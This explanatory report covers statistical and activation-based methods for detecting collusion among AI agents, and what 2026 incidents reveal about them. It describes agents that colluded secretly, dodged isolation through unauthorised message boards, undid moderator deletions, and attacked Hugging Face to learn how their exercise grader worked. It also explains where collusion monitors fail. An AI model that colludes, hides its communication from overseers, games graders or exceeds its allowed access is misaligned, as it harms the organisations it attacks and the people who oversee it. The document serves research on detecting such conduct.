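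### Shuffling rows and columns

When new runs are impossible, an auditor can shuffle the existing records. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) used two kinds of shuffle to study groups that couldn't exchange messages. Ten agents each guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl gives the example of a target of 55. If everyone guesses 5, the total is 50, which is too low, and if everyone guesses 6, it is 60, which is too high. Identical agents swing between the two, so a group succeeds only if some agents guess higher than others.

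The records form a table with a row for each round and a column for each agent. Here is an invented example in which agents A and B always match:

| Round | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

A row shuffle randomly reassigns each round's guesses among the agents. This keeps whatever was special about the round but breaks the link between a guess and the agent that made it. It tests whether particular agents have lasting roles or ties. In this example, A and B would match in all four rounds in only 1 of 81 shuffles.

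A column shuffle randomly reorders an agent's guesses across rounds. It keeps the guesses themselves but breaks their alignment with other agents' guesses, so it tests whether the agents' guesses vary together from round to round. Only 1 of the 24 possible orders of B's four guesses matches A's in every round.

Riedl's main text and appendix describe the column shuffle differently. In the main text, it preserves each agent's own pattern over time but disrupts the alignment across agents. In the appendix, it moves blocks of rounds jointly for all agents, so A and B would still match in all four rounds in every shuffle. The appendix version can test whether one round helps predict a later one, but not whether agents act alike within a round.

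Neither shuffle removes shared-model correlation on its own. When a model's favourites vary by task, the column shuffle has the same weakness as the shuffling null, because it destroys the copies' innocent matches along with any planned ones. The row shuffle is more promising if the auditor applies it only to agents with the same model, prompt and task, although Riedl did not test this use. It would then keep the total number of matches among the copies and test whether too many of those matches fall on the same pair. This could expose two colluders among 100 copies, but it would find nothing if all 100 were colluding in the same way, because no pair would differ from the rest.

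Riedl also subtracts the median of the shuffled values from the observed value. The result can depend heavily on the baseline. One analysis measured how well two agents' current guesses together predicted their next ones, beyond what either agent's guess predicted alone. It covered three conditions with 200 groups each: a plain prompt, a prompt that gave each agent a persona, and a prompt that added an instruction to think about what the others might do.

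In a version of the analysis that removed linear trends over time and sorted guesses into three levels, Riedl found a significant effect with the plain prompt (p = 0.0004) and with personas (p = 0.000003), but not with the added instruction (p = 0.991). When Riedl instead used a baseline of simulated agents that search by halving the range and don't try to complement one another, only the groups with the added instruction showed an effect (p = 0.025). Riedl considers this second baseline stricter because it removes what independent agents would do when they follow the same feedback.

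### How much should the baseline explain?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that any measure of excess agreement depends on how the analyst expects independent models to behave. Suppose two models each answer 60 percent of questions correctly. If their results were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of questions. But if half the questions are easy, with a 90 percent chance of success, and half are hard, with a 30 percent chance, then models that are independent within each group agree on 82 percent of the easy questions and 58 percent of the hard ones. That is 70 percent overall, and the extra 18 points come entirely from the differences in question difficulty.

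To account for difficulty, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. They reanalysed data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had studied, with this formula:

P(model *j* is right on item *i*) = Φ(*a*(*i*) θ(*j*) + *d*(*i*))

Here θ(*j*) is the model's ability, *d*(*i*) is higher for easier items, and *a*(*i*) measures how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so the formula could also account for which wrong answers models tended to choose. They then subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results and correlated what was left.

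The models' results were strongly correlated when the formula treated all items as equally difficult. Allowing difficulty to vary shrank the correlations substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the formula estimates difficulty from the same models' answers. In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues fitted it to OpenAI's models alone and found almost no correlation among them. A correlation among OpenAI's models appeared as they added other developers' models to the data. When the data contains only one family, a question that the whole family gets wrong looks hard. The weakness can be traced to the family only if models from outside it get the question right. Jo and colleagues saw the same effect with 40 random forests, a type of prediction program, that they had trained to predict people's incomes.

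A flexible enough null model can explain any joint behaviour as independent. For any pattern of yes-or-no results from *m* models, there is a hidden variable with at most 2^*m* values that makes the results independent once we know its value. The proof uses the joint result itself as the hidden variable. Suppose two bidders secretly agree each week whether both will bid high or both will bid low. The hidden variable is whether it is a "high week" or a "low week". Once we know that, both bids are certain, so neither tells us anything more about the other. The common cause here is the conspiracy, but the mathematics is the same as for an innocent common cause.

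Matching the control agents too loosely to the suspects leads an auditor to accuse innocent agents, while matching them too closely hides collusion. The system prompt and the memory are especially risky to match. If the operators wrote a plan into the prompt, or the agents saved one in memory, controls given the same prompt or memory will follow the plan too, and subtracting their behavior from the suspects' will remove the signs of collusion. One solution is to run the controls twice, once with the suspects' prompt and memory and once with ordinary ones for the same job. If the suspects look unusual only when compared with the second group, the cause is probably in the prompt or the memory, both of which the auditor can read.

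Jo and colleagues recommend choosing the null model from theory, not from the data, deciding what it may explain away, and repeating the analysis under every reasonable alternative. If the conclusions differ, the analyst should find out why. In the Hugging Face data, a formula with two kinds of ability sorted the models into two clusters, which matched the models' developers and families more closely than skill in any particular subject. Jo and colleagues rejected that formula as a null model because it would have explained away the similarity they wanted to measure. An auditor looking for collusion should instead choose a null model that explains away similarity within a model family, because that similarity is the innocent explanation the controls have to cover.

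### Identifying an undisclosed base model

Operators may not say which base model their agents use, and even a stated name can be wrong. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider or intermediary can silently substitute another model under the advertised name. The paper's test, LIDAR, gives a coding agent six small tasks and records whether it checks its edits, how it recovers from failures, and what it does when the instructions conflict with the software's tests.

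Other tests require less control over the agent. White and colleagues hold ordinary conversations with the agent. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) uses decoy services to identify AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. These services require an agent to write something before it can get the passwords it seeks. *Known By Their Actions* uses only what a website can observe.

| Test | Candidate models | Result when the true model is a candidate |
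|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | 6 | 98% correct |
| Wang and colleagues | 24 | 91–99% correct, depending on the harness |
| Pasquini and colleagues | 15 | About 90% correct |
| *Known By Their Actions* | 14 | Average F1 score of about 0.75 |

These results are too optimistic for an auditor who doesn't have a complete list of candidates. When Wang and colleagues added unlisted models from the same families, LIDAR's balanced accuracy, which gives listed and unlisted models equal weight, was about 80 percent. In *Known By Their Actions*, the AUROC for recognising an unlisted model was above 0.60 for most models, though only slightly for many of them. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when listed, scored below 0.5 on three of the four benchmarks when unlisted.

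Agents may also try to hide which model they run on. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the models' writing still helped to identify them. An auction site could use this method by asking for a short written reason with each bid. *CAPTA* (2026) instead asks the agent specially chosen multiple-choice questions and finds the candidate model whose usual answers fit best. Wang and colleagues warn that a provider can tune a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

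Identification errors matter more for pairs than for single agents. If a test is right 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it identifies both agents correctly in 81 percent of pairs. In the remaining 19 percent, the auditor may choose the wrong controls. The most dangerous error is to mistake two copies of one model for different models. In the 20-item example, this would lower the baseline from 10 matches to 0.2 and make copies that did not collude look as if they had.

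An auditor can sometimes test whether two agents have the same setup without identifying the model. White and colleagues trained a second classifier to judge whether two conversations came from agents with the same base model and system prompt, including prompts absent from its training data. Its AUROC was 0.77 with one conversation per agent and 0.94 with 50. A match would help the defence in a collusion case, because a shared setup could explain similar behaviour without coordination.

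### How many control runs?

A thousand innocent agents form 499,500 pairs, so a detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate would flag about 5,000 of them, and one with a 0.1 percent rate would still flag about 500.

Setting a threshold at 0.1 percent using only control runs requires at least 999 runs, each providing one independent pair. As with Silva and colleagues' shuffles, the smallest possible p-value with 999 control pairs is 1/1,000, and suspects reach it only if they are more alike than every control pair. The threshold is still rough because it depends on the single most similar control pair. About one time in 20, the true false-positive rate will be above 0.3 percent, which would mean at least 1,500 false accusations among the thousand agents.

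A Bonferroni correction for all 499,500 pairs, at an overall significance level of 1 percent, would require almost 50 million control pairs. In practice, the auditor has to estimate the probabilities of very unlikely results with a formula, such as the binomial distribution, and check the formula against the controls over the range of results they cover.

By the binomial formula, about one innocent pair in 38,000 would reach 25 matches, so we would expect 0.13 such pairs among the 4,950 that 100 copies form. The colluders' 25 matches are therefore suspicious, but they fall short of the Bonferroni threshold for 4,950 pairs, which is 28. Observing the colluders for longer would help more than adding controls. If they kept matching at the same rate for 400 tasks, the p-value would fall to about 4 in a billion, which would pass even the correction for all 499,500 pairs. But this works only if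 the baseline is right, because a longer record also makes a small error in the baseline look significant.

Control runs can be expensive. Running 999 separate pairs on 200 tasks takes 399,600 agent runs. The auditor can avoid most of these runs by comparing every control copy with every other, since 46 copies form 1,035 pairs and need only 9,200 runs. But one odd copy then affects 45 comparisons, which makes the threshold less reliable than one from 999 separate pairs. Each setup also needs its own controls. Ten base models in five harnesses make 50 setups and 1,275 possible pairings, including each setup paired with itself, before counting differences in prompt, memory or temperature.

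## What do published collusion detectors respond to?

Most researchers who build collusion detectors have drawn their innocent examples from agents that nobody asked to collude. A detector can then score well by recognising the request to collude, even if it cannot tell whether an agent acted on it.

### Classifiers on a model's internal state

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it reads and writes text. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about the model from these numbers. Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench to test whether probes can detect collusion. Its main part, Core, has 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents votes between two options. Each scenario runs twice. In one run, two agents get a private channel for planning and a secret instruction to push the worse option. In the other, no agent gets either.

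The probe learns a direction *d* that separates the colluders' activations from those of the honest members. A new agent's score *s* measures how far its activations point along *d*. To judge the whole committee, one rule takes the highest score. Another, called Deception Split, compares the two highest scores with the two lowest:

*S* = ½(*s*₁ + *s*₂) − ½(*s*₃ + *s*₄)

where *s*₁ is the highest score and *s*₄ the lowest.

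Probes for all four of the open-weight models tested reached an AUROC of 1.00 on Core. The best rule for each model reached 0.99 to 1.00 on a blackjack game in which one agent secretly signals the card count to another. Results were weaker on Transfer, a set of 72 runs in six other settings, such as code review and news editing. With Llama 3.1 70B, the best rule caught 38 percent of collusive runs at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Only 36 of the runs are innocent, so a 1 percent limit allows no false alarms, and a detector that meets it could still have an actual false-positive rate of about 8 percent.

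Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, take a different approach with a detector called AcMAS. They scale the activations of normally behaving agents to length one and average them into a prototype, μ. An agent with activations *h* then gets a divergence score:

δ = 1 − (*h* / ‖*h*‖) · μ

AcMAS flags agents whose score exceeds a threshold. In the tests, the agents it was supposed to flag had received harmful prompts or malicious messages, and the others had not. AcMAS achieved an F1 of 0.94 when agents worked in fixed rounds and 0.93 when each worked at its own pace. But the scoring formula doesn't measure relations between agents, so an unusual instruction could raise an agent's score whether or not it worked with others.

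### Agents that receive the instruction and refuse

Mainul Hasan Mohsin and Mohammad Shahidur Rahman tested both detectors against a harder innocent class in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, published in November 2026. They reused the 50 NARCBench scenarios with committees of three to eight agents that talked for four rounds and then voted. They also wrote 36 scenarios in which a board decides whether to accept a flawed change to a program. They report 2,500 committee episodes and 1,476 code-review episodes in the abstract, but their table of committee episodes adds up to 4,300.

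Several of the innocent groups resemble colluders. Some agents have a private channel but use it honestly, and others openly state a preference for the worse option. The most informative group receives the colluders' instruction and invitation word for word, plus a sentence saying that the agent has decided not to take part. These refusers declined in 681 of their 706 private replies.

Mohsin and Rahman also changed when the detectors score an episode. In NARCBench Core, detectors score it after the vote, when the outcome may reveal the collusion. An attempt counts as successful if every colluder votes for the option they were pushing, so all successful attempts contain such votes, and honest committees rarely do. A rule that flagged any episode with a vote for that option reached an AUROC of 0.990. Mohsin and Rahman therefore scored episodes after the last round of discussion but before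 the vote, and they included the 588 of 1,000 attempts that failed. The voting rule then had no votes to check, and the AUROC of two language models that judged the public conversation fell from 0.97 to 0.67.

This is partly because the public conversation often contains little evidence of collusion. In 57 percent of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. A classifier given every member's public position in every round detected only 5 percent of attempts at a 1 percent false-positive rate. So when a probe does better than a reader of the transcript, the reader may not have overlooked any evidence.

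Changing the innocent class had a similar effect on the detectors that use activations. The table gives the AUROC for separating colluders from two kinds of innocent case.

| Detector | Nobody asked the innocent to collude | The innocent got the instruction and refused |
|---|---|---|
| NARCBench probe | 1.00 (whole runs, on NARCBench Core) | 0.46 |
| AcMAS, as rebuilt by Mohsin and Rahman | 0.93 | 0.57 |
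| Four surface features | 0.88 | 0.54 |

Mohsin and Rahman got the 0.46 after retraining the NARCBench probe on their own episodes. The probe's training data had paired colluders only with agents that had no secret instruction, so it contained no examples that would teach the probe to distinguish receiving an instruction from following it.

The AcMAS results come from a rebuilt version because the original code is not public. At the threshold with the best F1 score, it flagged 88 percent of colluders, 85 percent of refusers and 76 percent of agents that used a private channel honestly. It also flagged 19 percent of agents with no special instruction, which alone would make the detector hard to use.

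The third detector in the table uses only how long an agent's messages are, when the agent speaks, how many messages it has written and how large the committee is. Without activations or message content, it reached an AUROC of 0.883 for colluders against ordinary committee members. A probe that scores 0.88 on that comparison therefore does no better than this detector.

### Removing the instruction

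Adding refusers to the training data seems to solve the problem. Mohsin and Rahman trained a new probe with refusers and the other lookalikes among its innocent examples. Before the vote, it caught 86 percent of attempts at a 1 percent false-positive rate, and it separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00.

But the refusers' prompts contain a sentence that the colluders' prompts lack, and the probe could rely on that sentence alone. To check, Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from the text given to the model, then rescored the same public messages. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less on code review (to 0.75) and in committees that ran on Mistral Small 24B (0.80) or Qwen3-32B (0.77), so the instruction accounts for most of the separation but not all.

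The drop may overstate the problem, since the probe had never been given text with the instruction removed and might do badly on such unfamiliar text. But a second test, which leaves the text intact, supports the same conclusion. In some episodes, the colluders received the instruction but made no private deal and did not vote for the chosen option. The probe flagged 59 percent of these episodes, compared with 90 percent of those where the colluders acted on the instruction and 5 percent of those with refusers.

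To look for the decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the instruction to collude but told them the choice was theirs. By a loose count, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. Because all of them had the same instruction, a probe could not separate joiners from refusers by detecting the instruction. A probe trained to separate the two groups, using the 674 clearest joiners, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios. It also separated the original colluders from the original refusers with an AUROC of 0.93, which fell to 0.73 when the instruction was removed.

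So the activations do contain some information about the decision, but this probe is a weak alarm. The best version caught 45 percent of attempts at a 1 percent false-positive rate, and its worst false alarms came from agents coordinating honestly. It seems to respond partly to private agreement, which honest agents also reach. More training examples did not help.

In a further test, Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal of colluding into the weights of the agents in the coalition's seats instead of instructing any agent to collude. The probe that had learned from refusers separated these agents from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995. At the threshold set on the main benchmark, it flagged every collusive run, but it also flagged 21 percent of runs with the honestly trained agents and 28 percent of runs with the unmodified model. An auditor would have to set a new threshold using innocent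 runs from the new setting.

### Departures from the assigned objective

*Colosseum* measures what agents do, so it needs no access to activations. In its tasks, the agents share a known objective, and an auditor can calculate how much better each agent could have done. In one task, six agents each claim a software ticket. The group earns more for completing important tickets and loses points when two agents claim the same one.

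An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the suspected colluders' average regret. If two suspected colluders could each have earned 1 more point and the other four agents could each have earned 4 more, the coalition's advantage is 4 − 1 = 3.

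*Colosseum* describes an agent's motives as a mixture:

*F*λ = (1 − λ)*F*ₙ + λ*F*꜀

Here *F*ₙ is the group's objective and *F*꜀ is the coalition's. At λ = 0 an agent works only for the group, and at λ = 1 only for the coalition. The λ specified in the prompt can differ from the λ that the agent's behaviour suggests. In unprompted collusion, the prompt specifies λ = 0, but the agents behave as if λ were above zero.

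The evidence about behaviour comes from the coalition's advantage and from a language model that reads the messages and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5. Neither measure is specific to collusion. Agents can fall short of the best result because they are bad at the task, and two copies of one model might claim the same ticket because both prefer it.

For this reason, the comparison with a control matters more than the raw score. The innocent class here is the paired runs without a private channel, which use the same model, problems and prompts. With the channel, the coalition's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, each tested on ten problems. If the channel had no effect, the advantage would still rise in 11 or more models about one time in three. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95 percent interval from −0.52 to 1.19.

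The judge's score rose more clearly, by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71). But the private channel adds messages for the judge to read, and some of them are harmless. In one example of what *Colosseum* calls unprompted collusion, an agent suggests that the two "avoid duplicates and cover more ground", which is what the group's objective requires. *Colosseum* acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of an extra channel. A second control, with an added channel that everybody can read, would help separate them.

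Only GPT-4.1-mini had a longer test. Over 50 problems, the channel increased the coalition's advantage by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). The researchers chose this model because its advantage had looked high in the first test, so the estimate is probably too large. The result is suggestive evidence that GPT-4.1-mini agents sometimes favour each other when they can talk privately.

### Tests on traces alone

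When suspected agents belong to different companies, an auditor often has neither their activations nor a shared objective to compare them with. *Audit the Whisper* (Tailor, 2025) addresses this case by using only the agents' observable behavior. According to Mohsin and Rahman, it applies several text-based tests to fixed groups over repeated runs and combines them into a sequential test, which adds up evidence as new runs arrive. In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) notes that *Audit the Whisper* relies partly on mutual information and was tested in environments without tools.

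Ghanem proposes a detector for agents that do use tools. The numerical results in the August 2026 paper are placeholders, so only the design can be assessed. It combines five kinds of evidence: the dependence between outputs and outcomes, a test that shuffles the agents' identities, unusual wording, timing, and patterns of tool calls. The main measure is mutual information:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))]

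*X* is an agent's output in a round and *Y* is an outcome that colluders might want to control, such as who wins a contract. The measure is zero if *X* gives no information about *Y*. Ghanem's null model assumes that the measure is close to zero when nobody colludes.

That assumption fails in an ordinary auction, where bids are supposed to determine the winner. If a supplier bids low in half of its auctions, and wins 75 percent of those and 25 percent of the rest, the mutual information between its bid and whether it wins is about 0.19 bits per auction, even without collusion.

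The design partly corrects for this by setting its threshold on control episodes. To allow a 1 percent false-positive rate, it flags only scores above the 99th percentile of the controls, whatever the controls' mutual information is. This works only if the controls match the suspects, including in their base model. Mohsin and Rahman found that even a change of task raised the false-positive rate. A threshold set for 1 percent gave 2.5 percent when they moved it from committees to code review, and 4.0 percent when they moved one from code review to committees.

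Ghanem's identity shuffle makes a different assumption, that innocent agents are interchangeable. If *g* is a statistic computed with the agents' real identities, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over many shuffles, the test score is

*z* = (*g* − μ) / σ

Agents with the same model, prompt and costs may well be interchangeable. But if one model bids better than another, its agents will win more often even if they don't collude, so this shuffle, like Riedl's row shuffle, is safer among agents that run on the same model.

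### Do the tests account for a shared base model?

All the agents in Mohsin and Rahman's main runs, including the colluders and the refusers, are copies of Qwen3-14B, so the shared model can't explain why a detector does or doesn't separate one group from another. Their controls resemble isolated-copy controls in this respect, except that these copies talk to one another. Because the runs include no mixed-model groups, they can't show whether a detector flags innocent groups more often when their members share a model.

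Different detectors probably respond to different things. Rose and colleagues derived Deception Split on the assumption that agents' scores are independent, which they accept is generally untrue. The scores of copies that read the same conversation may well rise and fall together. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ and each score has variance σ², the difference between two agents' average and the other two's has variance σ²(1 − ρ), compared with σ² if the scores were independent. A shift that affects all four copies cancels out, so similarity across the whole committee should reduce Deception Split's false alarms. But in a committee with two agents on each of two models, the scores could split by model unless the auditor standardised them for each model.

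Another NARCBench rule, Activation Alignment, uses the average cosine similarity between the agents' activations. Because this measures likeness directly, its baseline has to come from copies of the same model. AcMAS keeps a separate prototype for each base model, so it doesn't flag agents just for running on a different model from the rest.

None of these experiments was designed to test honest copies of a model that make the same suspicious choice, but Mohsin and Rahman's code-review task comes close. Every proposed change has a hidden flaw, and some honest boards approved changes anyway, so the voting rule detected only 15 percent of successful collusion at a 1 percent false-positive rate, although its AUROC was still 0.98. If several copies of a model missed the same flaw, that would be shared-model correlation. However, the board members had also read one another's arguments, and there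 were no mixed-model boards for comparison.

The same ambiguity affects tests in which nobody told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues ran a game in which two agents check each other's work but can't send enough evidence for a proper check. They counted a round as collusive if at least one agent accepted the other's work anyway, which happened in 229 of 480 rounds. Probes trained on NARCBench Core separated these rounds from the rest with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.73. Rose and colleagues say it is unclear whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly. If two copies of a model judged badly in the same way, there was no collusion to detect, and a low AUROC would not mean the probes had failed.

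*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) uses a similar game to study how collusion persists. The rules require an agent to reject its partner's work unless it has seen the complete log, which is always too long for the channel. A reward for correct verdicts gives the agent an incentive to accept anyway. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept. The experiment studies agents rather than testing a detector, but it includes both unrewarded copies and mixed models.

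Pairs of copies that never received the reward did not collude, so in this game a shared model was not enough to produce joint acceptance. A shared model was also not necessary. After collusion had formed, Cahyono replaced one agent with a fresh agent on a different model and kept giving the reward, and collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

Even here, joint acceptance is weak evidence that the agents depended on each other in a given episode. When the reward stopped without notice, pairs running on GPT-6-Luna both accepted in 78 percent of episodes. Agents with their original partners accepted in 88 percent of their verdicts, and two agents accepting independently at that rate would both accept in 77 percent of episodes (0.88 × 0.88). This comparison can't settle much, because any two agents with individual rates of 88 percent must both accept in 76 to 88 percent of episodes.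 But the GPT-6-Luna pairs had also never made an explicit agreement, and agents still accepted 73 percent of the time when their partner was replaced by one that always refused. The agents were linked mainly through their shared history. When Cahyono deleted their past messages to each other, the joint acceptance stopped.

Ghanem's planned experiment would come closest to measuring how a shared model affects false alarms. It would vary the share of colluders, including none, and whether the agents run on one model or several. The runs with no colluders would give separate false-positive rates for honest copies of one model and for honest mixed groups on the same tasks. However, the paper's results template compares the two kinds of population only by AUROC, which would not show whether honest copies set off more false alarms.

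## What do the records of the 2026 agent message boards show?

In 2026, OpenAI agents set up unauthorised message boards on a little-used German wiki and on an internal company server. They wrote to one another there at length, so their contact doesn't have to be inferred from similar behaviour. This makes the records useful for checking whether a statistical test detects the contact and whether a control shows how much difference it made.

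### The German wiki

On September 4, 2026, four researchers from the Nightingale Collective published a report about the wiki and released its logs. They estimated that agents calling themselves OpenAI models had posted about 18,000 times over six weeks, under about 3,700 self-chosen names. The agents were answering timed research questions in several rounds and used the wiki to pass answers to one another.

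*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives a timeline. Agents began posting lists of links on May 24, and a volunteer moderator noticed and started deleting them on June 2. In the week from June 16, the agents made around 13,000 edits. They stopped on June 22, apart from a brief return in early July.

### A test that could not fail

In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Shariq Murtuza used the logs to test whether the agents' edits were coordinated in time. The test counts pairs of revisions made to the same page within 24 hours under different names. It then shuffles the names across revisions 2,000 times to estimate the count expected by chance.

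The first version of the test kept only pairs with different names before shuffling. This is an easy mistake when the same code also draws a network of links between agents. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs were cross-agent, so the count of cross-agent pairs was already at its maximum and shuffling could only lower it.

Suppose a page has three revisions, two by agent A and one by agent B. The filter discards the pair of A's two revisions and keeps the two pairs that join A to B, so the observed count is two out of two. If a shuffle moves B's name to one of the other revisions, one of the kept pairs now joins A to A, and the count falls to one. No shuffle can produce a count above two.

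The p-value was 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, the lowest possible with 2,000 shuffles. Agents that had never read one another's posts would have produced the same value. Murtuza noticed the error only because the number of cross-agent pairs equalled the total number of pairs.

The corrected test forms the pairs without using the names. It covers the 606 agents with at least five revisions and leaves out eight general pages, such as the wiki's front page, that almost every visitor edits. Of the 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.55 percent) were cross-agent.

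Chance would have produced more contact between agents than this. If all 606 agents were equally active, two revisions picked at random would share a name about once in 606 times, so only about 45 of the pairs would be by a single agent. (Unequal activity would raise this number.) The real data had 3,110 such pairs. The test found more same-agent clustering than chance, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.001, again the lowest possible. Same-agent clustering exceeded chance at every activity threshold Murtuza tried. The cross-agent share fell from 94.37 percent with no threshold to 78.70 percent among agents with at least ten revisions.

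### Messages that the test did not detect

But the agents were writing to one another. Murtuza searched the revisions for words the agents used in messages, such as "relay", "cohort" and "timer", along with references to question rounds and sign-off lines. The search matched 4,320 of the 13,692 revisions in the full data, or 31.6 percent. An earlier search for general words such as "message" and "reply" had matched only 33 revisions.

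To validate the new list, Murtuza checked a sample of 132 matches and found at least one of the more reliable terms in each, so probably few matches were accidents, such as an @ sign inside a web address. The check doesn't show that another agent read or acted on a given message.

Both results can hold because the permutation test uses only names, pages and times, not the revisions' content. For example, one agent might build up a list of links on a page in ten revisions over an afternoon, while ten other agents each leave one message there. The 20 revisions form 190 pairs. In 45 of them, both revisions are by the list-builder, and the other 145, or 76 percent, are cross-agent. If the names had been drawn at random from a large pool, nearly all 190 pairs would be cross-agent. The page therefore counts as evidence of same-agent clustering, even though half of its revisions are messages to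 other agents.

The test was also poorly suited to detecting coordination. The expected cross-agent share was around 99.8 percent, so contact between agents could raise the share by at most about 0.2 percentage points, while a few long editing sessions could lower it by much more. The test also left out the front page, which had 2,327 revisions from 342 agents and much of the communication that the Nightingale Collective quoted. Adding the eight general pages back raised the number of pairs to 556,513 and the cross-agent share to 95.17 percent.

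### What shuffling names leaves unchanged

Even with a better statistic, shuffling names could not test for shared-model correlation. Suppose the agents never read each other's posts, but all ran on one model and, given the same question, went to the same page of the same wiki. Their revisions would form many pairs close together in time. Shuffling would leave these pairs unchanged because it moves only the names. The test can show whether a name tends to recur on a page, but not why thousands of agents chose this wiki.

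Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know why the agents went to the same wiki. Willison suggests that they were in training, and that training may have built knowledge of the wiki into the model, so later agents already knew where to look. In that case, their arrival at the same site would be shared-model correlation, much like copies of a model settling on a focal point. Coordination would begin only when they read and answered one another's posts. Researchers could test this with an isolated-copy control. They would give copies of the model the same questions and access to the wiki as it was before the first agent arrived, then count how many tried to post there.

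To run that control, an auditor would need to know which model the agents used. The early evidence only suggested who had developed them. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5 percent of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses, as do many other companies. OpenAI then acknowledged that "our agents wrote to several internet sites", in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints. This makes it almost certain that OpenAI developed the agents, but they could still have run on several different models.

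The names are not verified identities, since an agent could sign a post with any name. If one agent used two names, its editing session would count as cross-agent activity. If several agents signed as "OpenAIResearcher", messages between them would look like one agent returning to its own page, which would produce the same-agent clustering that Murtuza found. Registered accounts are not much more reliable. Li (2026) classified accounts on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, by the regularity of their posting times and judged only 15.3 percent of the active ones to be autonomous.

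Some of the agents' behaviour on the wiki is ambiguous for the same reason. In the logs, 62 revisions under 53 names can be matched to the particular moderator deletions they undid. These agents may have encouraged one another to resist, but copies of one model might also each restore a missing page without any encouragement.

A similar question is whether a naming habit spread from the wiki to the board inside OpenAI. In June, agents on the wiki noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they began making backup copies with names that started with "ZZZ". In July, agents on the OpenAI board began their messages with "zz". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, treats the wiki as the origin of the prefix. The investigators of the July board instead point to the tool that agents used to read it, which listed entries in reverse alphabetical order,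 so "zz" put a message at the top. They suggest that the first agent to use the prefix may have got the idea from an existing entry called "zzhacked". The two prefixes alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. It would help to know how often isolated copies, given the same listing tool, choose "zz" unprompted.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI let two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research study the July incident on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, from July 7. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and sent more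 than 70,000 messages and files by July 13.

About 700 of these agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the program that scored their exercises worked. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the same internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attack grew rapidly on July 11. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in, although some may have taken part only briefly. Many of the 533 had found the board a day or more earlier and had been working on other ways to cheat, so this figure is not the share that attacked soon after finding the board. The share of board agents taking part rose rapidly from about 20 percent once one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. So most of them probably joined because of the news that a method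 worked, more than because they had access to the board. Agents that found the board while the attack was under way joined very quickly.

### Each agent's past as a control

Wijk and colleagues had transcripts that show when each agent first came across the board. An analyst can therefore use an agent's record before contact as a control for its record afterward. If an agent starts probing Hugging Face's servers only after reading about them on the board, its base model alone can't explain the change.

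The wiki logs are not enough for this comparison because they record edits but not ordinary reading. An agent may have read others' posts for hours before its first edit, and it may also have been in contact with them elsewhere. Cormac Slade Byrd of the Nightingale Collective told Fortune (2026) that the agents "tried a variety of venues", and that later findings pointed to activity before and after the period in the original report.

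Because the ExploitGym agents found the board at different times, an analyst could also compare agents that had already found it with agents that hadn't yet, at the same hour. In an invented example, 70 of 100 agents already on the board at noon on July 11 are attacking Hugging Face, compared with 5 of 100 that will find the board that evening. Nothing that affected all the agents at noon can explain the gap of 65 percentage points. All the agents in both groups eventually found the board, so the groups are probably similar in other ways, provided they have been running for about the same time. Wijk and colleagues plot when each agent found the board and joined the attack, but they don't report this comparison.

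The main weakness of these comparisons is that agents did not find the board at random. The agents that found it had usually been given an exercise that could not be solved in the required way, which is true of an estimated 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's exercises. They searched widely for a way to cheat, and this led them to the board. The same search could have led some of them toward Hugging Face even if the board had not existed, so an impossible exercise is a common cause of both finding the board and attacking Hugging Face.

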